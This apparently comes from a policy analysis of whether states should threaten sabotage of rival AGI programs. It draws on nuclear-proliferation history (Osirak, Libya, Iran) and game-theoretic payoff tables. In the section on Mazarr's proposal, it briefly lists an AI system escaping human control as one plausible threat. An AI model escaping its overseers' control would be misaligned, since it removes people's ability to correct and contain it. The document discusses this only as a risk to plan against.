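The product is about 25 percent. These are Delaney's own judgments, and he treats them as largely independent, although he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected fierce retaliation. He expects the United States to back down partly because China, if it feared superintelligence enough to attack, would probably also agree to limit its own program. A better assurance of that would help, and if it made American compliance certain, his overall figure would rise to 42 percent. The remaining doubt is whether China would feel threatened enough to act and would dare to.

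Delaney is less hopeful about a promise in the other direction. He suggests that the United States could instruct its AI systems not to help overthrow foreign governments, but he finds it hard to imagine any commitment that would still bind the United States after it had gained a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this commitment problem makes preventive war especially plausible. If China took the lead, Washington would have the same doubt about Beijing's promises.

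Arnold shows how two states in this position could reason their way to war even if neither is greedy. Each thinks that if it looks close to superintelligence, the other will attack and it will lose, so it should attack first.

In the example, fear can be a stronger motive than greed for a first strike. After the threatener's show of force, with q at 0.9 and r at 0.3, a security-seeking state expects −3.1 if it continues its program and −3.3 if it stops. A first strike that would halt both programs is worth 3 minus the expected loss from war, so the state prefers to strike if that loss is below 6.1. A greedy state values a mutual halt at only 1 and expects −0.9 if it continues, so it would strike for that outcome only if the expected loss is below 1.9. The greedy state is the more willing of the two if the strike would cripple the threatener and let the attacker continue its own program. It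 would then accept an expected loss of up to 9.9, and the security-seeking state up to 8.1.

A first strike by itself is therefore poor evidence of greed. An observer could learn more from what the attacker does with its own program afterward and whether it offers to accept the limits it imposed on its rival.

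## How did states respond when their nuclear programs were threatened or attacked?

No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's AGI program to make it stop. Nuclear programs provide the nearest evidence of how a target would respond, because their peaceful and military uses are also hard to tell apart and rivals also want to stop them early. Pauly counts at least 21 occasions on which states threatened sanctions or force to enforce the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. He observes that the targets often wanted the bomb because they feared the countries threatening them.

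The comparison is limited because states have attacked few nuclear programs, and historians still dispute why several of the targeted states wanted them. The attackers also chose states they already considered dangerous, so these cases are a poor guide to how a state with a better reputation would behave.

### Which programs do states attack?

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found that states do this when they feel highly threatened by the prospect of that country getting the bomb. An attack is more likely if the two countries have fought before, if the target is highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests diverge.

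The estimated effect of earlier violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Fox and colleagues re-ran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figures. That confirms the calculation, but only new cases could show whether the pattern holds more widely. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that attacks are relatively rare.

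If attackers tend to single out aggressive states, greedy states will be more common among the targets than among all states with nuclear programs. Suppose that 30 of every 100 such states are greedy, and that rivals attack half of those but only a tenth of the 70 security seekers. They would attack 15 greedy states and 7 security seekers, so 68 percent of the targets would be greedy. Evidence that most targets hid their programs would therefore not show that security seekers would do the same. The attackers may also have been wrong about some of their targets, as the United States was about Iraq's weapons in 2002.

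### Iraq after Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq had bought from France in 1976 and described as purely scientific. Israel believed the reactor served a secret weapons program and called the attack self-defense. It struck before the reactor started up because destroying a running reactor could have caused a meltdown. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* judges the raid a success by Israel's own justification but arguably a strategic failure in the longer term.

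*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses new Iraqi sources and concludes that Iraq had no covert weapons program before the attack on the Osirak reactor and started one because of it. But losing the reactor also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The program was grossly inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb.

Defenders of Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor say it delayed an Iraqi bomb. Skeptics answer that Osirak was badly suited to making plutonium for a bomb, and that Iraq would probably have lost its supply of nuclear fuel if it had tried. They also disagree about what Saddam Hussein would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. If he would have sought a bomb anyway, the raid deserves credit for making his task harder, but if not, it created the program it was meant to prevent. Archives can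 show what Iraq decided after the raid, but they cannot settle that question.

Iraq had invaded Iran in September 1980 and went on to seize Kuwait in 1990, so most observers would call it greedy. Yet it responded to Israel's 1981 raid with more effort and more secrecy, as the spiral model predicts a frightened state will. It resembles Glaser's insecure greedy state. Israel had not offered to leave Iraq alone in return for any concession, so Iraq did not forfeit a promise of safety by hiding its work.

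The 1991 Gulf War interrupted Iraq's nuclear program, and sanctions and inspections followed. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of Pauly's book, draws on recordings of Saddam's meetings with his advisers. Saddam tried to admit only what he thought his opponents already knew, and he stopped making concessions once he decided that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. A security seeker could have reasoned the same way.

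### Libya's program and its surrender

Muammar Qaddafi began Libya's nuclear weapons program in 1970, the year after he took power. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, Pauly's chapter on Libya, he wanted prestige in the Arab world and hoped to cancel out Israel's nuclear deterrent, which would have made further conventional attacks on Israel possible. Israel did not threaten Libya directly, so these aims look greedy.

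In April 1986 American aircraft bombed Libya, hitting one of Qaddafi's homes, after Libyan-backed terrorists had attacked a Berlin nightclub. Qaddafi then began to describe nuclear weapons as a defense. In 1990 he said that if Libya had missiles that could reach New York, the United States would no longer think of attacking. Parts for a uranium-conversion plant started to arrive soon after the raid, and Libya hid them around Tripoli. It had signed the contract in 1984, so the raid may explain why it hid the parts but not why it bought them. Libyan officials had also learned from the preventive attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor to keep their enrichment sites secret and mobile.

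Until 1998 the United States wanted Qaddafi out of power, so he had nothing to gain by conceding. Libya tried to offer up the program before the United Nations imposed sanctions in 1992, but the response was cool, and in 1995 it decided to reinvigorate its nuclear work. Pauly does not count these years as good evidence for the assurance dilemma, because he thinks a demand that a ruler accept his own overthrow fails whatever promises come with it.

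In 1998 the United States and Britain tied relief from UN sanctions to Libya's surrender of two suspects in the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing, and separately tied relief from American sanctions to Libya's weapons programs. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999 but kept working on nuclear weapons. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it feared an American attack more and helped with counterterrorism. It also paid the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, who ran a black market in nuclear technology, between $100 million and $200 million for an enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges.

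Secret talks on the weapons began in March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. Qaddafi suspected a trap in which he would give up his only deterrent and get nothing back. In October, American and British intelligence intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Hard-liners in Washington wanted to announce the seizure, but the Americans and British told Libya privately. One of Qaddafi's sons later said this discretion had reassured his father that the two governments were not looking for an excuse to attack. Libya let in a technical team within two weeks and admitted to much more after the CIA shared a recording of Libya's dealings with Khan.

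On December 13, 2003, American troops captured Saddam. Qaddafi then hesitated and asked for assurances that he would not be next, which suggests that threats alone did not move him. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, telephoned him and promised a positive response, and Libya announced on December 19 that it would give up its nuclear program. In Pauly's coding, the American threat was about as credible in March as in December, but the assurance was far stronger in December.

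Other accounts of Libya's disarmament give less weight to assurance. President Bush and Vice President Cheney credited the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, stresses intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) thought American forces in the region undoubtedly had an effect, but that Qaddafi more likely concluded he needed Western contracts and markets more than the weapons. The Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, in which Braut-Hegghammer discusses her later research, describes the program as failing.

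If the program was failing, Libya gave up less than a state close to building AGI would. Pauly replies that Libyan leaders believed in 2003 that they were only a few years from a weapon. He admits that he has less direct evidence of how Libya received some of the signals, such as the American effort to keep hard-liners out of the talks. The case still shows that a government with an aggressive past will sometimes stop its weapons program.

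Libya later got most of what it had bargained for. The United States restored full diplomatic relations in 2006, and that June Britain and Libya signed a letter promising not to use force against each other. In 2011 the United States and Britain joined the intervention in Libya's civil war that helped topple Qaddafi, who died in the war. The former diplomat William Burns wrote that Qaddafi had kept his side of the nuclear bargain. The advisers who debated the intervention with President Obama barely mentioned that bargain, though a few younger staffers worried that Iran might conclude it needed a bomb. This suggests that officials can let a promise to spare a rival lapse because they are thinking about something else, even if nobody meant to deceive.

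### Iran from Stuxnet to late 2026

Around 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by changing their speed. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. Iran had to replace about a thousand centrifuges, but it kept adding more and had installed about 19,000 by 2013. The saboteurs had made no public demand, so Iran could not have ended the sabotage by complying.

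In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear program, including a 3.67 percent cap on uranium enrichment. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* attributes this partly to better assurance. The Obama administration separated its nuclear demands from its complaints about Iran's missiles and foreign policy, legislation limited Congress's ability to interfere with sanctions relief, and Israel decided at the time not to strike alone. Iran agreed to this four years after Qaddafi's fall, so his fate had not made every Western promise ineffective.

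The United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran waited about a year and then began to exceed the agreement's limits. In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, much closer to the 90 percent that a bomb requires. This is the clearest example of a program that sped up after sabotage, although Iran may also have wanted more to bargain with in the talks under way in Vienna.

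Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, two days before Iranian and American negotiators were due to meet in Oman, and the United States joined in. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The day before the bombing, Iran had declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, and inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

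A second war began on February 28, 2026, with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that the IAEA had lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That would be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. In October, IAEA director Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council that the agency had identified no effort since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged sites.

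The strikes on Iran seem to have stopped the work that inspectors used to watch, but they also ended most of the inspections. Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief written long before these wars, warned that attacks can drive a program underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security. Nobody outside Iran can yet tell whether that has happened. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* notes that the IAEA cannot rule out that Iran has diverted material from peaceful uses.

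On November 15 Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors would not return to the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected that the agency wanted to learn how well American weapons had worked. A greedy state with uranium to hide would say this, but a frightened state would also have reason to keep a damage report from countries that might bomb it again.

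The United States has offered Iran weak assurances. A memorandum signed in June 2026 would have required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium. In return, the United States would have waived sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The deal soon fell apart over the Strait of Hormuz. At the start of December, the two sides were still in a standoff there and the United States was blockading Iranian ports, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

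Sky News Arabia reported in late November that Trump said any new American strike would certainly hit a site called Pickaxe Mountain, though he added that Washington had seen no real activity there. The threat was meant to push Iran toward a deal, but Iranian officials could infer that leaving a site idle would not protect it.

Analysts disagree about whether Iran is greedy or security-seeking. Its rivals cite its support for armed groups across the region as evidence of greed, while its leaders describe that support as a way to keep enemies far from its borders. Iran has enriched uranium to 60 percent, which is hard to explain by a need for electricity, but a government might want such uranium for a bomb, as a deterrent short of a bomb, or as something to trade in negotiations. Iran has always denied that it wants nuclear weapons.

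### Do the responses reveal the target's type?

| Case | What the target faced | What its program did next | Assurance on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Israeli air strike | Went covert, on a slower route | None |
| Libya, 1986 | American air strikes | Continued, with more secrecy | None, since Washington wanted a new regime |
| Libya, 2003 | Sanctions, fear of invasion, a seized shipment | Stopped | Better relations, personal messages, discreet handling |
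| Iran, about 2010 | Covert sabotage | Kept expanding | None |
| Iran, 2015 | Sanctions and the prospect of strikes | Accepted limits and inspections | Sanctions relief tied to the nuclear issue alone |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Two bombing campaigns | Visible work stopped, uranium unaccounted for | Temporary relief, with more strikes possible |

The type of state explains little of these differences. Iran accepted limits in 2015 and shut out inspectors ten years later under the same supreme leader, and Libya expanded and later gave up its program under the same ruler. Both made their largest concessions when a serious threat came with a specific promise. In the numerical example of sabotage against an AGI program, either type stops if punishment and restraint are both likely enough, so stopping under these conditions reveals little about motive.

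The link with assurance is suggestive but is based on only a handful of cases. Promises usually came with sanctions relief, which a target might have wanted for its own sake. In both successes, the coercing governments also knew a great deal about the secret program, which made denying it less useful.

Syria does not fit the pattern. In 2007 Israel destroyed what the IAEA later judged was very likely a Syrian reactor, and Syria never rebuilt it, although nobody had promised to leave the country alone. A weak state may stop because it lacks the means to start again. South Africa is a partial exception. It refused to join the NPT in the 1970s and 1980s because its leaders thought that sanctions over apartheid would continue anyway, which supports Pauly's argument. But it dismantled its bombs as white rule neared its end, when both its political system and the offers from abroad were changing.

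None of the states in the table is an agreed example of a security seeker, so there is nothing to compare the apparently greedy ones with. Pauly also limited his case studies to bargaining between states that were not allies, which leaves out South Korea and Taiwan. Both gave up weapons programs under American pressure in the 1970s and 1980s. Both had obvious reasons to fear a hostile neighbor, but they could stop because doing so preserved American protection, while continuing put it at risk. Their cases suggest that security seekers do respond to threats when stopping is safe, but neither Washington nor Beijing can offer the other that kind of protection.

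Threatening or attacking a program may also change the motive that an analyst is trying to identify. If Qaddafi wanted a bomb for prestige and regional ambition before the 1986 U.S. raid on Libya and for defense afterward, the raid changed the program's purpose. Models that give each state a fixed type cannot represent this change. Likewise, if a government began an AGI program to gain commercial or scientific leadership, an attack might give it a military reason to continue.

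### How an AGI program differs

The states in these cases ran their nuclear programs themselves and depended on a few hard-to-replace sites. Private companies own many of the most important AI data centers, and some Chinese companies use advanced chips in third countries. An attack on AI data centers could therefore damage services that people use every day, or hit a country outside the dispute.

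Private victims can distrust a promise too. In 2017, hackers linked to North Korea used the WannaCry ransomware to lock the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. A week later, only about 300 victims had paid. Pauly attributes this to the lack of a credible promise that payment would restore the files, though some victims may have had backups.

A trained model could also survive an attack more easily than a reactor. Iran's uranium is valuable partly because it may have survived the destruction of the buildings, but there is a fixed amount of it. A trained model's file can be copied to many places at almost no cost. Sabotaging data centers would slow the training of new models and limit how many copies could run, but it would not reliably destroy the models already trained.

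Faster AGI development could favor either side. After the attack on Osirak, Iraq took about ten years to approach a bomb, so the delay from its slower route mattered only if someone used the time. If two states were months from AGI, a half-year delay might decide which of them led, and a threat of sabotage would be more frightening. But promises take time to negotiate and verify. The final talks with Libya lasted nine months and followed years of earlier contacts, and inspectors were still waiting to return to Iran's bombed sites 17 months after the first strikes. If a decisive advance took weeks, governments might have to choose between sabotage and restraint before they could negotiate inspections or a halt.

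The targets in these cases also had little ability to hurt their attackers. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of military retaliation did not deter states from attacking nuclear programs. This finding does not answer the objection that no government would dare to carry out MAIM's threat, because their data cover only targets without nuclear weapons, and the United States and China both have them.

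An example from before the nuclear age is more instructive about how a strong target responds. In 1941 the United States restricted oil exports to Japan, which got about 80 percent of its oil from America, to check its expansion in Asia. Japan offered concessions that autumn, and Washington twice responded with new demands. Pauly argues that Japanese leaders concluded the embargo would continue whatever they did, and so chose war. Japan was plainly expansionist, but its leaders were also afraid, and the lack of a reliable way to end the embargo helps explain why Japan struck first.

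In the Cuban missile crisis, the target had nuclear weapons. President Kennedy threatened to invade Cuba and destroy the Soviet missiles there. He also promised not to invade if the Soviets removed them, and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Pauly cites evidence from Russian archives that Khrushchev was ready to remove the missiles in return for the promise alone. But those missiles had only just arrived in another country, and the Soviet Union kept the rest of its arsenal. A government that had to halt its AGI program would be giving up work at home that it might consider essential to its future.

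## What should a state do when it cannot tell which type it faces?

Kennedy's threat and promise together gave the Soviet Union a reason to remove its missiles from Cuba whether it was greedy or frightened, so he did not have to settle why Khrushchev had put them there. A government that cannot judge the motives behind a rival's AGI program can look for a similar policy that does tolerably well against either type.

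### Three policies compared

Suppose the government has three options:

- It can threaten to sabotage the rival's program unless the rival halts it.
- It can show restraint, slowing its own program and making no threats.
- It can follow a mixed policy: protect its own laboratories, offer limits that both sides can inspect, and threaten the rival only if it breaks them.

The table gives each policy an illustrative loss against each type. A higher number is worse.

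| Policy | Loss if the rival is greedy | Loss if the rival is security-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 3 | 6 |
| Restraint | 10 | 0 |
| Mixed policy | 4 | 2 |

Nobody has measured these losses, but their order follows from the arguments of Jervis and Glaser. Restraint lets a greedy rival take the lead, while a threat may push a frightened one into a race or a war it did not want. Against a greedy rival, the mixed policy does slightly worse than a threat because the rival may take the offer of limits as a sign of weakness. It also brings some loss against a security seeker, because protection is expensive and even a conditional threat causes some alarm.

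Let p be the chance that the rival is greedy. The expected losses are

- threat: 3p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 3p
- restraint: 10p
- mixed policy: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

If the government can only threaten or show restraint, it should threaten when p is above 0.46. If it can also choose the mixed policy, the mixed policy is best when p is between 0.25 and 0.80.

| Chance that the rival is greedy | Threat | Restraint | Mixed policy | Best |
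|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 | Restraint |
| 30% | 5.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 | Mixed policy |
| 46% | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.9 | Mixed policy |
| 70% | 3.9 | 7.0 | 3.4 | Mixed policy |
| 90% | 3.3 | 9.0 | 3.8 | Threat |

The advantage of the mixed policy is that people who disagree about the rival can agree on it, although it is never the best reply to a rival whose type the government knows. An analyst who puts the chance of greed at 30 percent and a colleague who puts it at 70 percent would disagree about whether to choose threat or restraint, but both should prefer the mixed policy. A build-up that raised the first analyst's estimate from 30 to 42 percent, as in the example based on Kydd's model, would not change that choice.

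The mixed policy also makes good intelligence about motives less valuable. A government that knew the rival's type would threaten a greedy state and show restraint toward a security seeker, for an expected loss of 3p. If p is 46 percent, that knowledge would reduce its expected loss by 3.2 if it could choose only between restraint and a threat, and by 1.5 if it could also choose the mixed policy. A government that shares Rosato's doubts and refuses to estimate p could compare the worst loss under each policy, which is 10 for restraint, 6 for a threat and 4 for the mixed policy.

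These results depend on the losses, as the next table shows.

| Change to the losses | With two options, threaten above | Mixed policy is best between |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.25 and 0.80 |
| A lead matters less (restraint toward a greedy rival costs 5) | 0.75 | 0.67 and 0.80 |
| A threat is more likely to bring war (threatening a security seeker costs 12) | 0.63 | 0.25 and 0.91 |
| A lead is decisive (against a greedy rival, restraint costs 30 and the mixed policy 8) | 0.18 | 0.08 and 0.44 |
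| Protection and inspection work less well (the mixed policy costs 5 and 3) | 0.46 | 0.38 and 0.60 |
| Protection and inspection work badly (the mixed policy costs 6 and 4) | 0.46 | Never |

Two governments with the same estimate of their rival can reach different conclusions if they disagree about the value of a lead. If both see a 50 percent chance that the rival is greedy, the one that thinks a lead is decisive should threaten, while the one that thinks a lead matters little should show restraint. The dispute between Fearon and Hendrycks et al. about the value of a lead therefore matters as much to this choice as the dispute about China's or America's motives.

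Every row also assumes that threats work fairly well against greedy states. By the counts Pauly reports, American threats have succeeded less than a third of the time. If the loss from a threat were 6 against a greedy rival as well, the mixed policy would be better than a threat at every value of p.

### Where protection, threats and reassurance conflict

A mixed policy works only if its parts do not undermine one another. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three kinds of measures a state can use to keep a rival from attacking its AI program.

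Mueller calls the first approach "protect and preempt". A state can intercept attacks, hide its facilities, harden them, or build enough spare capacity to recover. These measures work whatever the rival intends, so the state does not need to know the rival's type. But it must pay for them in advance, and an attacker can pick whichever weak point is left. Poor odds also deter an attacker only if trying costs something, and some ways of attacking an AI program are very cheap. He also includes striking the rival's means of attack first, which affects a frightened rival quite differently from a state strengthening its defenses.

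Under "threaten and respond", the state tries to deter an attack by threatening retaliation. Mueller doubts that retaliating against the attacker's own AI sector would be enough, since a state that is losing the race might gladly accept the loss of both programs. Nuclear weapons probably discourage a large attack on American or Chinese data centers. They do much less to discourage small or ambiguous attacks, and neither side knows exactly where the threshold for retaliation lies. A government can announce which acts will bring retaliation, but the rival may then carry out attacks that fall just short of them. A rival that expects to stay anonymous may ignore the threat.

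"Reassure and reward" works by making peace more attractive. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AGI race could feel the same way. Possible measures include joint development by American and Chinese companies, greater openness about AI projects, and deliberately leaving one's own AI infrastructure exposed. He warns that reputations change slowly, because a suspicious rival can nearly always find something that confirms its suspicions. A government that stops racing should not expect the rival's opinion to improve much. He adds that promised rewards can be withdrawn, so they work best when the benefits continue only as long as the rival behaves well.

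Several measures that help with one approach make another harder:

| Measure | What it helps | What it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening data centers | Protection | Reassurance that depends on staying vulnerable |
| Sharing technology and opening laboratories | Reassurance | Protection, since the rival learns how to attack |
| Building forces that can retaliate | Threats | Reassurance, since the same forces can strike first |
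| Disabling the rival's military AI | Protection | Reassurance, since it looks like preparation for war |

Other measures protect against a greedy rival while doing little to threaten a security-seeking one. Spare capacity threatens nobody, though it reduces efficiency. Most steps that protect an AI program add little to a state's power to attack. Mueller sees no drawback to being able to trace an attack to its source, which would also help an innocent rival that might otherwise be blamed. A government unsure of its rival's type has good reason to start with these measures.

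Mueller also recommends that the leading state avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its military power, since an insecure rival will act on what it believes. He concedes that the American government has little influence on those beliefs compared with companies that exaggerate to attract investors. Trump's claim that Americans had "just invented SI" suggests that the government may not want to show such restraint.

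In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller build a fuller strategy around protection, modeled on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry resilient and develop the means to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled forces. They want leaders to avoid disaster and keep as many long-term options as possible, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Those options are most useful to a government that may later learn it misjudged its rival.

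### Mazarr's alternative to threats of sabotage

Mazarr would drop the threat of sabotage altogether. He calls his proposal Resilient Equilibrium, and it has four parts:

- The United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, and use new AI capabilities with visible restraint.
- The United States learns as much as it can about AI programs in China and elsewhere, including accidents and misuse.
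- It keeps investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
- It makes its AI industry, infrastructure and society much better able to withstand attacks and accidents.

The fourth part is central to the plan. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and to advance unevenly across fields. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries and factories would still have to make products, so many of the benefits would take years to appear. On this view, no single moment would let one state dominate the rest. The more likely danger is a series of separate threats, such as a terrorist's AI-designed pathogen, a cyberattack on infrastructure, or a system that escapes human control. Few of these would come from another great power, and destroying a rival's data centers would not prevent them.

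Mazarr also disputes the comparison between MAIM and the Cold War. He argues that MAD kept the peace because neither side gained by striking first, while MAIM would make striking first a standing policy. His plan would restore the Cold War logic by making an attack on an AI program both ineffective and likely to bring retaliation.

Mazarr believes that a state would lose little by showing restraint toward a greedy rival, because the rival could not gain a decisive lead. His plan therefore depends more on the speed of AI progress than on the rival's motives. He reports that leaders on both sides so far seem to share his view that the contest is gradual, but he admits that this could change if one clear threshold appeared. A government that had promised never to preempt would then want some other protection, and he proposes resilience to absorb the shock.

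Two parts of the plan could make the promise harder to believe. Washington could use the same intelligence to track Chinese progress and to choose targets for sabotage, and Beijing could not be sure which use it intended. American investment meant to avoid falling behind would also look much like an attempt to get ahead. Either type of state could make the promise, so the promise alone does not reveal which type is making it. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises to be enough, and treats them as a base for further measures.

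### Joining a threat to a promise

A government that keeps a conditional threat has to make the promise attached to it believable. The mixed policy loses only 2 against a security seeker because that rival expects the government to leave it alone if it keeps to the limits. If the rival doubts this, it will react much as it would to a plain threat.

Let b be the chance that a security-seeking rival believes the promise. Suppose the mixed policy costs 2 if it does and 6 if it does not, so the expected loss against that rival is

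2b + 6(1 − b) = 6 − 4b

| Chance that a security seeker believes the promise (b) | Mixed policy is best when p is between |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 and 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.40 and 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.45 and 0.50 |
| Below 21% | Never |

If the promise is unconvincing, the government thus has little reason to choose a mixed policy and must again guess whether p is above or below 0.46. The table can also be used to judge individual measures. A new weapon for disabling data centers might lower the loss against a greedy rival, but if it reduced b from 50 to 25 percent, the mixed policy would be the best choice for almost no value of p. Inspections that also bind the threatening state would raise b, as would the separate punishments for separate demands that Pauly recommends.

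A promise can also change how a greedy state interprets the threat. Under the deterrence model, such a state takes any concession as a sign of weakness. A limit that applies equally to both sides is less likely to look weak than a one-sided concession, especially if the government announces it along with the penalty for breaking it.

### What if a peaceful rival changes later?

All of this assumes that the rival's present type matters. A skeptic can object that it doesn't, because a rival that is peaceful today may become greedy once it is powerful, and nothing it says now can prevent that.

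The objection draws on Fearon's (1995) *Rationalist explanations for war*, which showed that under very broad conditions two rational states can find a settlement that both would prefer to a risky and costly fight. Fearon found essentially two rational reasons why they might still fail to agree on one. A state may have reason to misrepresent what it knows about its own strength and resolve, or it may be unable to commit credibly to the settlement. He traced the security dilemma to the second reason.

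Suppose two states evenly share something worth 100 in each of two years. If one attacks now, it has a 50 percent chance of winning everything in both years, but the war costs it 20, so it can expect

0.5 × 200 − 20 = 80

If it keeps the peace, it gets 50 this year. By next year its rival will have AGI. A content rival will leave the even split alone, but one that has turned greedy will take everything. If m is the chance that the rival turns greedy, peace is worth

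50 + 50(1 − m) = 100 − 50m

Attacking is better if m is above 0.40, even if the rival is peaceful at the time. A binding promise to keep the even split would be worth 100 to each state, which is better than war for both, but the rival cannot make one. Hendrycks and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue for MAIM.

Present motives still matter in this example because they are evidence about m. A government with a long record of restraint may turn greedy, but it is less likely to than one that has just seized a neighbor's territory. The cost of war matters too. If it were 60, attacking would be worth only 40, and peace would be better even if the rival were certain to turn greedy. In his notes, Fearon cites Jack Levy's argument that preventive considerations rarely cause a war by themselves.

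The possibility that a rival's motives will change also justifies threats less than the skeptic supposes. Suppose a government is 90 percent sure its rival is peaceful, and treats a rival that will turn greedy as if it were greedy already. With the original losses, it should move from restraint to the mixed policy if a peaceful rival has more than about a 17 percent chance of turning greedy, and to a threat only if that chance is above 78 percent. Even this calculation overstates the case for threats, because a threat may give a rival that is still peaceful a reason to change.

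Rivals can also change for the better, as the Soviet Union did under Gorbachev. Mueller finds it odd that people who predict breathtaking economic and technological change also assume that the hostility between Washington and Beijing will stay the same, when both countries will probably have new leaders before AGI arrives. Suppose each type has a 20 percent chance of turning into the other. A government that now sees a 10 percent chance that its rival is greedy should expect a 26 percent chance later, and one that now sees a 90 percent chance should expect 74 percent. The possibility of change moves both estimates toward the middle, where the mixed policy does best.

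The government's actions can also affect whether its rival changes. In Glaser's account, pressure from abroad strengthens hard-liners, so a policy meant to guard against a future greedy government could help bring one to power. The bombing of Libya seems to have given Qaddafi a defensive reason to want nuclear weapons, one he had not stressed before.

Another reply is Fearon's more recent argument that AGI would not undo nuclear deterrence, so a rival that turned greedy after winning the race would still face a nuclear arsenal. He infers that fear of another state getting AGI first is a weaker reason for costly or extreme measures than many people think. The commitment problem he described in 1995 is most severe when a shift in power lets the winner take whatever it likes, and he doubts that AGI would produce such a shift.

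If he is wrong about that, governments would do better to limit the shift in power than to rely on promises about how the winner will behave. Under an inspected limit on both programs, neither state obtains a monopoly, so neither has to trust what the other would do with one. Either government could still break the limit after a change of leadership, so the other would need to discover the violation early enough to resume its own program.

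The skeptic's case is strongest if one state could quickly gain a lead that no arsenal could offset, and inspectors could not detect the attempt. Evidence that the rival was peaceful would then do little to reassure a government. But the rival would have the same reason to fear that government, and each would have a reason to attack first, even if both wanted only safety.

### Do models of the AGI race depend on motives?

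Game theorists have begun to model the AGI race directly, and they usually give both states the same motives. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) and *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) analyze when two states would hold back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies a race that has already begun.

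| Model | What both states want | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | Survival | Superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage | Each holds back if it trusts the other to do so |
| Abraham and colleagues | The gains from AGI, less a shared risk | Both know all the payoffs, which are the same for each | Both race if the gain from racing alone exceeds the risk |
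| Root | Economic growth, with security concerns added in later versions | Each gains by sabotaging the other | Mutual sabotage, unless shared risks build up |
| Tan | The prize for deploying first | Second place is worth almost nothing | Both deploy too early, however large the risk |

Katzke and Futerman assume that all states are security seekers. They borrow this premise from advocates of a US race to show that it counts against racing. If superintelligence would be decisive, a race invites a preemptive attack, losing control of the system would be a disaster for its owner, and success would give a few people at home enormous power. Both states would therefore prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, which is Jervis's Stag Hunt.

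They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and the one it leaves behind gets 0. (Their printed table reverses those last two payoffs, which seems to be a slip, because holding back would then always be best.) With trust of t, a state should hold back if

10t ≥ 2t + (1 − t)

so it needs trust of only 0.11. This supports their claim that verification can be far from perfect.

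The result holds despite some doubt about the rival's type, but only because being left behind is hardly worse than racing in these payoffs. If being left behind were worth −10, the state would need trust of 0.58. If a race were also nearly as disastrous, at −8, the required trust would fall to 0.20. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore depends on the dangers of a race being almost as bad as defeat. A greedy state might accept those dangers for a chance to dominate. Katzke and Futerman write that rational states that recognized each other as rational would have little need for verification, since neither would have a reason to cheat. But a greedy state can be rational and still have reason to cheat.

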